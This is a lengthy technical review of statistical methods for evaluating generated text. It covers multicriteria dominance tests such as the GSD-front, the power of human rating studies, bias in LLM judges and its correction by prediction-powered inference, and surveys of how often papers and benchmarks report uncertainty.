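A weighted sum would turn these metrics into one number, but Garces Arias and colleagues ask who decides the weights, giving the example of 0.5 for coherence, 0.3 for diversity and 0.2 for a human rating. A novelist and a writer of safety instructions would probably choose different weights, and so could rank different systems first.

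Human ratings are also difficult to average because they are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2, and averaging assumes equal steps. Suppose system X gets the ratings 3, 3, 3 and 3, and system Y gets 5, 5, 2 and 1. Y has the higher average, 3.25 to 3. If a reader thinks the step from 2 to 3 is worth twice as much as the others, the five levels become 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, and X has the higher average, 4 to 3.75. Both scales put the ratings in the same order, so we can't tell from the ratings alone which average is right. Automatic metrics are usually cardinal, so the size of a difference can be interpreted.

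Most papers in the survey reported each metric separately instead of choosing weights to combine them, which leaves readers to decide what to do when the metrics conflict. The share that reported metrics separately rose from 83.9% in 2022 to 88.0% in 2024, while the share that analyzed several metrics jointly fell from 10.2% to 7.6%.

### A comparison that needs no weights

In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) developed a way to compare classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on several metrics without choosing weights. Three of them also worked on the text generation paper, which applies the method to decoding strategies.

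In an invented example, systems A, B and C each continue four prompts. Each continuation gets an automatic score from 0 to 1, which is cardinal, and a human rating from 1 to 5, which is ordinal.

| System | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 5 | 0.6, 3 | 0.7, 4 | 0.4, 2 | 0.60, 3.5 |
| B | 0.6, 3 | 0.6, 5 | 0.3, 2 | 0.7, 4 | 0.55, 3.5 |
| C | 0.7, 5 | 0.7, 1 | 0.8, 5 | 0.8, 5 | 0.75, 4.0 |

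The list of scores for one text is its quality vector. The method goes from these vectors to a set of competitive systems in five steps:

1. Order the vectors. Vector x is at least as good as y if it is at least as high on every metric. So (0.7, 5) is better than (0.6, 3), but (0.7, 1) and (0.4, 2) are incomparable.
2. Order the improvements. The improvement from y to x is at least as large as the one from y′ to x′ if two conditions hold. On every cardinal metric, x − y must be at least x′ − y′. On every ordinal metric, the range from y to x must enclose the range from y′ to x′. A move from a rating of 2 to 5 is therefore at least as large as a move from 3 to 4, whereas moves from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 have no order.
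3. Collect the compatible utility functions. A utility function u turns a vector into one number. It is compatible if u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x is at least as good as y, and u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(x′) − u(y′) whenever the first improvement is at least as large as the second.
4. Compare the systems. S dominates S′ if its expected utility over the population of prompts is at least as high for every compatible u. This is generalized stochastic dominance, or GSD.
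5. Keep every system that no other system strictly dominates, meaning that no rival dominates it without being dominated in return. This set is the GSD-front.

Each compatible function is one defensible way to combine the metrics. Dominance requires all of them to agree, so nobody has to pick one.

In the example, A strictly dominates B, even though B's texts for prompts 2 and 4 are better. Expected utility doesn't depend on which prompt each text answers, so we can match the two systems' texts by rating instead of by prompt. A's texts are then (0.7, 5), (0.7, 4), (0.6, 3) and (0.4, 2), and B's are (0.6, 5), (0.7, 4), (0.6, 3) and (0.3, 2). A's text is at least as good as B's in each match, so A's average utility is at least as high under every compatible function.

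C has the highest average on both metrics but doesn't dominate A. One compatible function assigns 0 to texts rated 1 and assigns 1 to all others, which would suit someone who mainly wants to avoid terrible output. Under this function, A averages 1 and C averages 0.75. Another compatible function, the automatic score itself, favors C, so neither system dominates the other and the front contains both. An ordinary results table would show C's averages in bold but wouldn't show that one in four of its texts got the lowest rating.

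An older alternative, the Pareto front, excludes a system only if a single rival is at least as good on every metric and better on some, for every test item. It would keep B in the example. When Jansen and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 data sets using accuracy and computing time, the Pareto front contained all seven, while the sample version of the GSD-front contained three.

*Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement* (Jansen et al., 2023) explains that comparing plain averages is an extreme case of generalized stochastic dominance (GSD). GSD reduces to comparing expected values when there is full cardinal information, and to ordinary stochastic dominance when there is none. Ordinary stochastic dominance requires one system to do at least as well as the other under every increasing utility function.

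Other researchers have built dominance tests for language models. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applies them to toxic output and failure to follow instructions, and compares the resulting rankings with one based on mean win rate, a common leaderboard score. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) develops a test that covers several metrics at once and accounts for how they depend on each other.

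### From a sample to a test

The front in the example describes only four prompts. Suppose the systems continue a fifth, and A's text gets (0.4, 1) while C's gets (0.7, 5). We can now match each of A's five texts with one of C's that is at least as good. C now strictly dominates A, so A drops out of the front. Garces Arias and colleagues therefore call the sample version "a mere descriptive statement", just like a table of averages.

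To make a claim about other prompts, they use a permutation test. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate system is outside the front, which means that at least one rival dominates it. (The test assumes that no two systems are exactly equivalent.) The researchers test the candidate against each rival in turn, with the null hypothesis that this rival dominates the candidate:

1. For every compatible utility function, subtract the candidate's average utility from the rival's. The test statistic is the smallest of these differences.
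2. Pool the quality vectors of the two systems. With 50 prompts there are 100 vectors.
3. Split the pool at random into two groups of 50, and compute the same statistic for these groups. Repeat this many times.
4. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the observed statistic is below about 95% of the random ones.

If the rival dominates in the sample, no compatible function favors the candidate, so the statistic is at least zero. A negative value means that at least one function favors the candidate. But a value slightly below zero is weak evidence, because there are so many functions that one will usually favor the candidate by chance, even if the two systems are equally good. The random splits show how far below zero the statistic tends to fall by chance alone.

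(In their formula for the statistic, Garces Arias and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, though they refer to Jansen and colleagues for the test itself. The order above is the one that matches the null hypothesis.)

Steps 2 and 3 ignore which texts continue the same prompt, so the test will tend to miss real differences when some prompts are harder for every system. Swapping the two systems' vectors within each prompt would keep the texts paired by prompt.

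A single dominating rival excludes the candidate from the front, so the researchers must reject the null hypothesis for every rival before concluding that the candidate belongs. If they reject it for only four of five rivals, the fifth may still dominate the candidate.

Because this rule requires every test to reject, it needs no correction for multiple tests. If the candidate is outside the front, at least one rival dominates it, and the test against that rival has at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting. The chance that all the tests reject can't be higher than that. However, requiring every test to reject lowers power. If five independent tests each had an 80% chance of rejecting, all five would reject only 33% of the time. Tests that share a candidate aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is conservative.

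They also offer a version that finds the largest group of rivals among which the candidate is competitive, using a stricter threshold for each test. They tried it on a support vector machine classifier with six rivals and a threshold of 0.05/6. Four of the six tests rejected the null hypothesis, so they concluded that the classifier belongs to the front of the group made up of itself and the four rivals in those tests.

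### Human text against five decoding strategies

Garces Arias and colleagues used the test to examine whether human-written text is still competitive with machine text. They took 50 prompts, 25 from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 25 from the news site WikiNews. For each prompt they had the original human continuation and five continuations by Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model used a different decoding strategy for each:

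- Beam search keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step.
- Contrastive search balances the probability of the next word against a penalty for repetition.
- Temperature sampling draws the next word at random after adjusting how strongly probable words are favored.
- Top-k sampling draws from the 50 most probable words.
- Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to more than 95%.

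The resulting 300 texts were each 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Two members of the research team rated them from 1 to 5 without knowing where each text came from. The third metric was Q*Text, an automatic score that combines perplexity, coherence and diversity.

| Source of text | Q*Text | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Top-p | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
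| Top-k | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Temperature | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

Q*Text ranks the three sampling strategies in the opposite order from both human raters, with temperature sampling highest on Q*Text and top-p sampling lowest. The averages have no error bars, and some of the gaps are tiny. Rater 2's averages for top-k and temperature differ by 0.02, which is a total of one rating point over 50 texts.

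All five tests of the human text were significant at the 5% level, so the researchers could reject the hypothesis that human text is outside the front. If the test's assumptions hold, then for each decoding strategy there is at least one compatible way of combining the three metrics under which human text is better than that strategy's text on average across the population of prompts.

This is a much weaker claim than "human text is better", which would require human text to do better under every compatible function. The averages make that plausible, but the researchers tested only whether human text was in the front. All six sources could still be in the front, since each might be best for someone. The result also doesn't measure the size of any difference.

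Some of the paper's wording understates the result. Garces Arias and colleagues write that human text "is not significantly outperformed" and that they find no evidence that it is redundant. An experiment with three prompts would nearly always support those statements too, because it would be too small to find anything. But the null hypothesis of their test is that some strategy dominates human text, so rejecting it is positive evidence that none of the five does. In the published version, they clarified that membership in the front doesn't make human text superior in an absolute sense.

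The ratings may have favored human text. The raters were told to judge quality by how "human-like, fluent, and coherent" a text seemed, so resembling human writing counted as part of quality. Hiding the source doesn't remove this advantage. The raters also knew the field, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary readers might judge differently. The two raters agreed moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.518 and 82.7% of their ratings within one point of each other.

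Using Q*Text also conflicts with the argument for the method. Q*Text is a weighted average of the three automatic metrics, with penalties for extreme values. Its developers set its nine parameters to maximize its correlation with earlier human ratings. The dominance test doesn't need weights to combine Q*Text with the ratings, but Q*Text itself still contains weights. In the June version, Garces Arias and colleagues mention Q*Text as an example of "naive aggregations". They could have entered coherence, diversity and perplexity as separate metrics, though this would have made more pairs of texts incomparable.

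### Prompts that nobody drew at random

Like Miller's standard errors, the permutation test assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one population. Jansen and colleagues point out that researchers often know little about why a test suite includes the items it does and have no way to sample at random from all problems. The prompts in the text experiment came from two sources, and Garces Arias and colleagues describe them in the June version as "a curated selection".

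Applying a benchmark average to new prompts requires the same sampling assumption as a significance test, so doubts about that assumption are not a reason to reject only the tests. Jansen and colleagues argue that benchmark studies should aim to make statements about a well-defined population. They calculate how far the sampling assumption can fail before a result stops being significant.

Their check supposes that k of the s test items come from some other distribution, about which nothing is known. They call these items contaminated, which here has nothing to do with leaked test questions. Nobody knows which items they are, so the check takes the worst case, using the least favorable value of the statistic for the real data and the most favorable one for each random split. With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the p-value becomes the share of random splits whose statistic does not exceed the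 observed one by more than

2k/(s − k)

With 50 prompts, this margin is 0 if none are contaminated, about 0.04 if one is, and 0.08 if two are.

In the text experiment, four of the five comparisons stayed significant with at most one contaminated prompt out of 50, and the fifth with at most three. The overall result required all five to be significant, so it held with at most one contaminated prompt. The support vector machine result held with up to 7 contaminated data sets out of 80.

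One in 50 is a small allowance, but it is a worst-case figure. Two prompts from the least favorable distribution possible could remove significance, while two slightly unusual prompts would probably change very little. The procedure is also conservative even when no items are contaminated, so failing the check with two prompts doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

The seriousness of the violation depends on which population the claim is about. If the population is an equal mix of Wikipedia and news prompts, having 25 of each is no problem, because fixing the shares in advance usually makes an average more precise than drawing all 50 from the mix at random. If the claim is about Wikipedia prompts alone, half of the sample comes from another distribution, and the check allows for only one such prompt. Garces Arias and colleagues define the population as whatever the WikiText and WikiNews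 prompts were sampled from, which doesn't settle which of these cases applies.

The check also poorly suits some kinds of dependence. Each rater scored 300 texts, and Garces Arias and colleagues note that an exceptionally good text can influence the ratings that follow it. Raters may also become stricter or more lenient as they learn what machine text looks like. This could shift most of the ratings slightly, whereas the check allows for a few prompts that are arbitrarily wrong. Showing each rater the texts in a different random order would help more than a larger allowance for contamination.

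Researchers can also make the sampling assumption true for a smaller population. WikiNews is a finite collection, so a script can draw 50 articles from it at random. The test's conclusion then applies to WikiNews, and readers can judge how closely WikiNews resembles the text they want to generate.

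## Ratings of generated text by people and by language models

When researchers don't trust an automatic metric, they usually ask people to rate the outputs. These ratings come closer to measuring what readers want, but their average still depends on which texts and raters were sampled, and both samples tend to be small.

### How many rating studies report uncertainty

Van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, surveyed 89 papers from 2018. INLG, a conference on text generation, supplied 51 of them, and the other 38 came from the ACL meeting's tracks on translation, summarization, question answering and generation. The survey found that 33% of papers reported a statistical analysis of their human ratings to check whether the findings were significant. That percentage probably covers only papers with a human evaluation.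 Other figures in the survey imply there were about 50 of those, which would mean 16 or 17 papers reported an analysis. Some papers ran a test without stating a hypothesis, and others stated a hypothesis but never tested it.

The samples were small. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were 100 rated items and four annotators. The number of items ranged from 2 to 5,400. Only 55% of papers specified how many people took part.

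*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent count for long-form generation, which it defines as free-form text other than translations and code. The researchers started with 9,172 papers from the ACL's conferences between 2023 and 2025. A keyword search, followed by a majority vote of three language models, narrowed these to 1,891 papers that seemed to study long-form generation and include a human evaluation. The researchers then read a sample of 356 of these papers from 2024 and 2025 themselves. They excluded 72 that did not meet these criteria and coded the other 284.

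| What the paper reported about its human evaluation | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of rated samples | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9.6% |
| Power analysis to choose the sample size | 0% |

Mei and colleagues give the fourth figure as 9% in their main text. The difference between this and the 33% from 2018 doesn't show that reporting has collapsed, because the two surveys asked different questions. The newer survey's question didn't list significance tests, so a paper that gave only a p-value would probably count as a "no". A paper that gave only a standard deviation counted as a "yes", although a standard deviation alone doesn't show how precise the average is. The coders also gave credit for any information at all, and they looked only at the first human evaluation in each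 paper.

Two of the lead authors and three students did the coding. After three weeks of training, each took separate batches of papers, and one lead author rechecked 105 of the papers that other people had coded. To measure reliability, the team compared the students' answers on five papers with the lead authors' consensus. On yes-or-no questions they agreed 81% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51. (A sample passage later in the paper gives 73% and 0.54.) Kappa adjusts for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

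κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.51 with 81% agreement implies chance agreement of about 61%, so the coders covered roughly half the distance from chance to perfect agreement, which is moderate. The kappa is also an average over 23 questions, and five papers are too few to check agreement on the statistics question alone. If one paper in ten reports such a figure, a set of five will more often than not contain none. Mei and colleagues also had a language model code 125 of the papers. On the statistics question, it matched the human coders 94% of the time, compared with about 90% for a program that always answered "no".

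An appendix table in the survey understates the standard errors of its percentages. Mei and colleagues bootstrapped these percentages, which few papers of this kind do, but the table gives the standard error of the 9.6% as 0.07 percentage points. The usual formula for a share of 9.6% in 284 papers gives 1.7 points, and an interval from about 6% to 13%. The other standard errors in the table are too small by about the same factor, 22, which is roughly the square root of 500, the number of bootstrap redraws. Apparently the researchers divided the spread of the redrawn percentages by the square root of the number of redraws. That spread is already the standard error, and the extra division makes the result shrink as redraws are added, even though the data stay the same. A figure caption in the same paper gives the correct range, 1 to 3 points.

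Even at the top of the interval, about seven papers in eight gave no measure of spread or uncertainty for their ratings. None of the 284 papers in the sample used a power analysis. If 1% of such papers used one, a random sample of this size would contain none only about 6% of the time, so the true share is probably below 1% or not much above it.

### What 170 ratings can detect

Among the papers that reported their sample sizes, Mei and colleagues found a median of 170 rated samples and three annotators. The researchers in those studies could have used a power analysis to learn in advance what a study of that size could detect.

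Suppose raters compare the outputs of systems A and B on 170 prompts, with one preference per prompt and no ties, and prefer A 55% of the time. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/170), or 3.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 47.5% to 62.5%, so A could be well ahead of B or slightly behind.

To find the number of preferences n that would detect a true win rate of p with 80% power, we can use

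n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 sets how far from 50% a result must fall to be significant. The 0.84 adds enough margin that 80% of repeated studies would pass that threshold. For p = 0.55, n is about 780.

| True win rate | Power with 100 preferences | Power with 170 | Preferences needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 7% | 8% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 17% | 26% | 780 |
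| 60% | 52% | 75% | 190 |
| 65% | 86% | 98% | 85 |

A median-sized study is adequate when one system is clearly better, but it can rarely detect the small improvements that papers often claim.

Low power also makes significant results tend to exaggerate the difference between systems. With 170 preferences, A has to win at least about 58% of the time for the result to be significant. If its true win rate is 55%, any significant win overstates its 5-point margin over 50% by at least half. Published margins will therefore tend to be too large if researchers publish mainly significant results.

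Three annotators who each judge all 170 pairs produce 510 preferences, which would fall short of 780 even if they were independent. They aren't, because annotators tend to agree about which text is better. If any two annotators' preferences on the same pair have a correlation of r, the 510 preferences are equivalent to 510/(1 + 2r) independent ones, or about 283 when r = 0.4.

This calculation still treats the three annotators as the only people whose opinions matter. If the claim is about readers in general, the annotators are a sample of three. If readers differ in how often they would prefer A, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, the average of three randomly chosen readers has a standard error of 6/√3, or 3.5 points, from differences between readers alone. Having the same three readers judge more texts does not reduce this error.

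Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, included both kinds of variation when they estimated the power of human evaluations. They first collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at EMNLP 2019, another large conference in the field. Each comparison used a rating scale to compare a new system with the best existing one. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons, and 57% used three ratings per item. The number of ratings per item was missing for 34%, so readers could not have worked out the power of those comparisons.

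Papers rarely report how much their raters vary, so Card and colleagues estimated this from several large datasets in which many people had rated texts from several systems. They fitted a model that separates variation between texts, in how generous raters are, and in which system each rater favors. They used the results to simulate experiments with a known difference between two systems, ran a significance test on each, and counted how often the test detected the difference.

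With the variation typical of most of these datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the difference was at least a fifth of the scale's full range, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even with low variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on that scale required ten or more ratings for each of 100 items. In the experiment by Garces Arias and colleagues, the two raters scored human writing 0.38 and 0.76 points above the best machine strategy. That experiment compared people with a fairly small model, and the difference between two versions of one system would usually be smaller.

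Card and colleagues also looked for signs that researchers publish only their favorable results. If they do, small studies should show larger effects than big ones, since a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. The correlation between study size and effect size went in that direction but was weak and not significant (p = 0.32), so the result is inconclusive.

Researchers usually analyze ratings as if the steps of the scale were equal, which can reverse a ranking and can also lower power further. *Human evaluations in NLP are even more under-powered than you think* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) uses simulations to compare this analysis with ordinal models, which use only the order of the ratings. The ordinal models were better at detecting small differences, especially when ratings varied a lot.

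Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measures how often the winner on a small test is not the best on a larger one. A small language model sorted 120 customer-support messages into categories, using eight different prompts. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the messages and chose the prompt that scored highest on them. In 43% of the draws, that prompt was not the best on the full set.

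The bootstrap, the usual method in earlier sections, did poorly on samples this small. Its ordinary 95% intervals for the difference between two prompts contained the true difference in only 88% of draws, and intervals from a variant meant to correct for bias and skew did so in 82%. In broader simulations, ordinary bootstrap intervals for paired right-or-wrong scores were still too narrow with 100 items. For fewer than 100 items, Arawjo recommends other formulas, such as the Wilson interval for a single proportion and the Bonett–Price interval for a paired difference. This matters for human ratings because the median number of items in the 2018 survey was 100.

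### Language models as raters

Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, while a judge model can score thousands of outputs in an afternoon. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 papers on text generation for phrases describing evaluation methods. They found 19 papers with an LLM judge in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. These are almost certainly undercounts, because the search patterns were strict to avoid false matches. Mei and colleagues, who read the papers in their own sample, found a judge model in about half of them.

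The two surveys also differ on whether judge models are replacing people. Schmidtová and colleagues found that the share of papers with a human evaluation had stayed between 34% and 42% since 2018. Yearly counts by Mei and colleagues imply that this share fell from about 66% in 2024 to 43% in 2025 for long-form generation. Both could be right, since the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues also covers translation and many other tasks. Mei and colleagues used language models to classify the papers, and those models made a fair number of mistakes.

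In the broader survey, 38.6% of the papers with an LLM judge reported no human evaluation. The rest had some human ratings to check the judge against. Most of Arawjo's study is about what researchers do with that check.

### High agreement and false positives

Researchers usually have people score a small subset of the outputs, compute kappa or a correlation between those scores and the judge model's, and report that agreement is high. They then run a significance test on the judge's scores for the whole set. Arawjo cites eleven papers as examples of tests on raw judge scores, though nobody seems to have measured how common the practice is.

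As with BLEU, a significant difference in judge scores does not necessarily mean that people would prefer the higher-scoring system. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to one system's style, the systems' average scores really do differ, and the test can correctly detect that difference.

Agreement measures are poor at revealing such favoritism because they mostly reflect whether the judge scores good texts higher than bad ones. For example, suppose two systems each produce 200 texts, and people would give both the same average score on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The judge's scores equal the human scores plus some random noise, with an extra 0.15 points for every text from the second system. The table shows how the noise affects the correlation between judge and human scores, and how often a test at the 5% level would find a difference between the systems.

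| Standard deviation of the judge's noise | Correlation with people | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 61% |
| 0 | 0.99 | 71% |

The judge that agrees best with people produces the most false positives. All four judges have the same bias, but the more accurate ones have less noise in their scores. Less noise means a smaller standard error, so the same bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference.

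Collecting more judge scores also makes the problem worse. For the judge in the third row, the false positive rate rises from 20% with 50 texts per system to over 99% with 1,000.

Arawjo found similar patterns in much larger simulations with several kinds of bias. For scores on a continuous scale, false positives rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human scores. For five-point ratings and most agreement measures, they peaked at an agreement of about 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to 5% only above 0.99. Kappa was more useful for right-or-wrong scores, where higher agreement meant fewer false positives. This is probably because a judge can favor a system on such scores only by misjudging whole answers, which directly lowers kappa. But one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time.

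These rates depend on how much bias the simulations assume, so we can't use them to estimate what share of published results is wrong. When the simulated judge had no bias, the tests gave false positives about 5% of the time, as they should, at every level of agreement. A noisy judge doesn't raise the false positive rate if its errors are unrelated to which system wrote the text, but we can't distinguish such a judge from a biased one by its kappa.

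### A spurious finding about student essays

To show that this can happen with real judges, Arawjo used 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had already scored the essays. The average scores for the four topics ranged from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.47).

Arawjo then described an invented researcher who has no human scores for most of the essays and wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic. Six models from six providers score every essay, and the researcher averages their scores. Two people who don't know each essay's topic group rate 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. Weighted kappa between the people and the panel of models is 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

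A test of whether the judge scores differ among the four topics gives p = 0.00019. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly even after correction for multiple tests. For example, essays on distance learning score 0.17 points lower than essays on positive attitudes (p = 0.0003). The researcher would presumably publish this. But compared with the trained raters, the panel scored essays on being busy 0.15 points higher and essays on distance learning 0.06 points lower, and these small shifts account for most of the result.

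After Arawjo corrected for the judges' errors using the 120 human-rated essays, the p-value was 0.31. To check that this was not luck, Arawjo redrew the human-rated essays 300 times. The corrected test found a significant difference in 15 of the 300 draws, the 5% expected if the topics were equal. The kappa was reassuringly high throughout, with a median of 0.63.

Arawjo chose these topics because the trained raters' averages were so close. The demonstration therefore shows that a well-checked panel can produce a false finding, but gives little evidence of how often panels do. The texts were also written by students, and judges could do better or worse when comparing two language models, depending on whether they like one model's style.

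A biased judge can also hide a real difference. In a second demonstration, with simulated scores, Arawjo gave a writing assistant new instructions that made its feedback better but shorter, and used a judge that scored longer feedback higher. The true improvement was 1.5 points out of 25. On 60 test cases, the raw judge scores showed a difference of −0.08, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. Correcting the scores with 15 human-labeled cases per version gave an estimate of 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge's agreement measure, 0.83, did not reveal the bias.

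### Correcting a judge with human labels

The correction that Arawjo used is called prediction-powered inference. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for combining many cheap machine predictions with a few reliable measurements. It allows the judge to be biased, estimates the bias from a random sample of human labels, and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the result. To compare two systems:

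1. Have the judge score both systems on a large set of prompts, and compute the average gap.
2. Choose a smaller set of prompts at random from the same population, and have both people and the judge score the two systems on them.
3. For each of these prompts, subtract the judge's gap from the human gap. The average of these differences is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the judge's gap from step 1.

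Suppose the judge puts A ahead of B by 6 points out of 100 on 1,000 prompts, with a standard error of 1.5. The uncorrected interval, about 3 to 9 points, looks like a clear win. On 100 separately labeled prompts, the human gap averages 5 points less than the judge's, so the correction is −5, with a standard error of 4. The corrected lead is 1 point.

The two sets of prompts are separate, so the squares of the standard errors add. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(1.5² + 4²), or about 4.3. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to 9 points, which includes zero, so the evidence no longer shows which system is better.

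The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the 5 points of bias, which the researchers estimated from 100 prompts. Subtracting the bias but keeping the judge's original standard error would give an interval of about −2 to 4, which is far too narrow. The uncertainty in the bias also limits how much judging more prompts can help. With 100,000 judged prompts, the judge's standard error would fall from 1.5 to 0.15, but the corrected estimate would still have a standard error of 4.

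If the human gap varies from prompt to prompt as much as the judge's gap does, human scores on the 100 prompts alone have a standard error of 4.7 points, and adding the judge lowers it only to 4.3. A refined version of the method, PPI++, can lower it further by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the labeled data. The weight is near 1 if the judge is accurate and falls toward 0 if it is useless, so a useless judge leaves the human result almost unchanged. Here the best weight is about 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 3.7.

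The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. If people label n of the N prompts that the judge scored, the labels are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

labels without a judge. For 100 labels and 1,000 judged prompts, this gives:

| ρ² | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 122 |
| 0.4 | 156 |
| 0.6 | 217 |
| 0.8 | 357 |

Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2, where the gain barely justifies the effort. On five-point ratings, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a weighted kappa of about 0.6. The student-essay panel reached about this level for its test, and it made 30 human ratings per topic as informative as about 47. Agreement is therefore a useful guide to how much a judge adds once its bias has been corrected.

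By the earlier sample-size calculation, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 human preferences. Under the formula, adding 10,000 prompts rated by a judge whose ρ² is 0.4 reduces that to about 480, still almost three times the median sample that Mei and colleagues found. With a ρ² of 0.6, the number falls to about 330.

Arawjo applied the correction to nine common significance tests, including several based on ranks, and released them in a free software package, evalstats. In simulations that varied bias, noise and sample size, the corrected tests kept the false positive rate close to 5%. They also detected real differences more often than tests on the human labels alone.

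These results assume that the researchers choose the labeled items at random. If they label only short outputs, they learn how the judge errs on short outputs, and the correction may be wrong for the rest. For a paired comparison, people also have to label every system's outputs for the same prompts. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system and won't report corrected results with fewer than 15.

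Researchers also need to keep the labeled items away from the people who write the judge's instructions. If those people revise the instructions to remove the judge's disagreements with the labels, the judge will do unusually well on those items. A correction estimated from them will then be too small, because the judge makes more errors on other items.

Perfect agreement is a problem for a similar reason. If the judge matches people on all 30 labeled items, the estimated correction and its standard error are both zero, so the method adds no uncertainty for the judge's errors. But a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would still match people on all 30 items about 21% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labeled items per system, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low. These keep the estimated correction at zero but make its standard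 error greater than zero.

The method also treats the human labels as correct. If the human raters prefer longer answers too, the correction will shift the judge's ratings toward that preference, and the interval will be centered on a value that reflects it.

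## Benchmark papers and the wider language-model literature

The people who build a benchmark decide how many questions it has, whether several questions share a passage, and what its scoring script prints, so they have more influence than most researchers over whether later papers report uncertainty.

### 445 benchmark papers

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from three machine learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three language-processing conferences (2020 to 2024). A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those papers and kept 445. In a random sample of 50 papers, GPT-4o mini kept eight of the nine that a person would have kept.

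Of the 445 papers, 16.0% (about 71) used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". Later in their paper, Bean and colleagues describe this figure as the share with "any statistical testing", and a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), describes it as the share that "used statistical tests". Both descriptions are less accurate, because reviewers were asked which statistical methods a paper used to aggregate and compare its results, and "mean and variance" was one of the example answers. A paper that reported a variance but ran no test could apparently count, so the share with a significance test is probably below 16%.

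One reviewer coded each paper, and two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Across 30 categorical questions, they agreed 68.1% of the time on average, with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. This version of kappa sets chance agreement at 1/k for a question with k possible answers.

Reviewers agreed 95% of the time on whether the benchmark was publicly available, but only 54% of the time on whether the paper explicitly defined what it measured, barely better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The published agreement figures don't include the question about statistics, so the average agreement is only a rough guide to how reliable the 16.0% is.

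If the reviewers overlooked the statistics in 30% of the papers that had them and wrongly credited 2% of the others with having them, the true share would be about 21%. If they overlooked 20% and wrongly credited 5%, it would be about 15%. The true share could be half only if they missed the statistics in more than two-thirds of the papers that had them, which seems very unlikely.

The low share is surprising because these papers mostly use scores that are easy to analyze. Exact matching, which marks an answer right or wrong, appeared in 81.3% of them, and 40.7% used no other metric. For such scores, anyone can calculate a basic standard error from the accuracy and the number of questions. Only 17.1% used an LLM judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Both kinds of score need the more complicated methods described in the preceding section.

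### Twenty-four widely used benchmarks

A year earlier, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) had scored 24 benchmarks on 46 good practices, giving each practice 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. The researchers prioritized commonly used benchmarks and included 16 for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and 8 for other AI systems. At least two of them reviewed each benchmark independently and then agreed on a score.

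The average score for reporting statistical significance was 5.62. This is a poor result, because a benchmark got 5 points if its developers mentioned a practice without following it. For 14 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers neither evaluated the same model more than once nor reported significance or uncertainty.

For the other ten benchmarks, or 42%, the developers did at least one of these things. This share is much higher than 16.0%, but repeating a run was enough to qualify, and a third of the benchmarks were not for foundation models.

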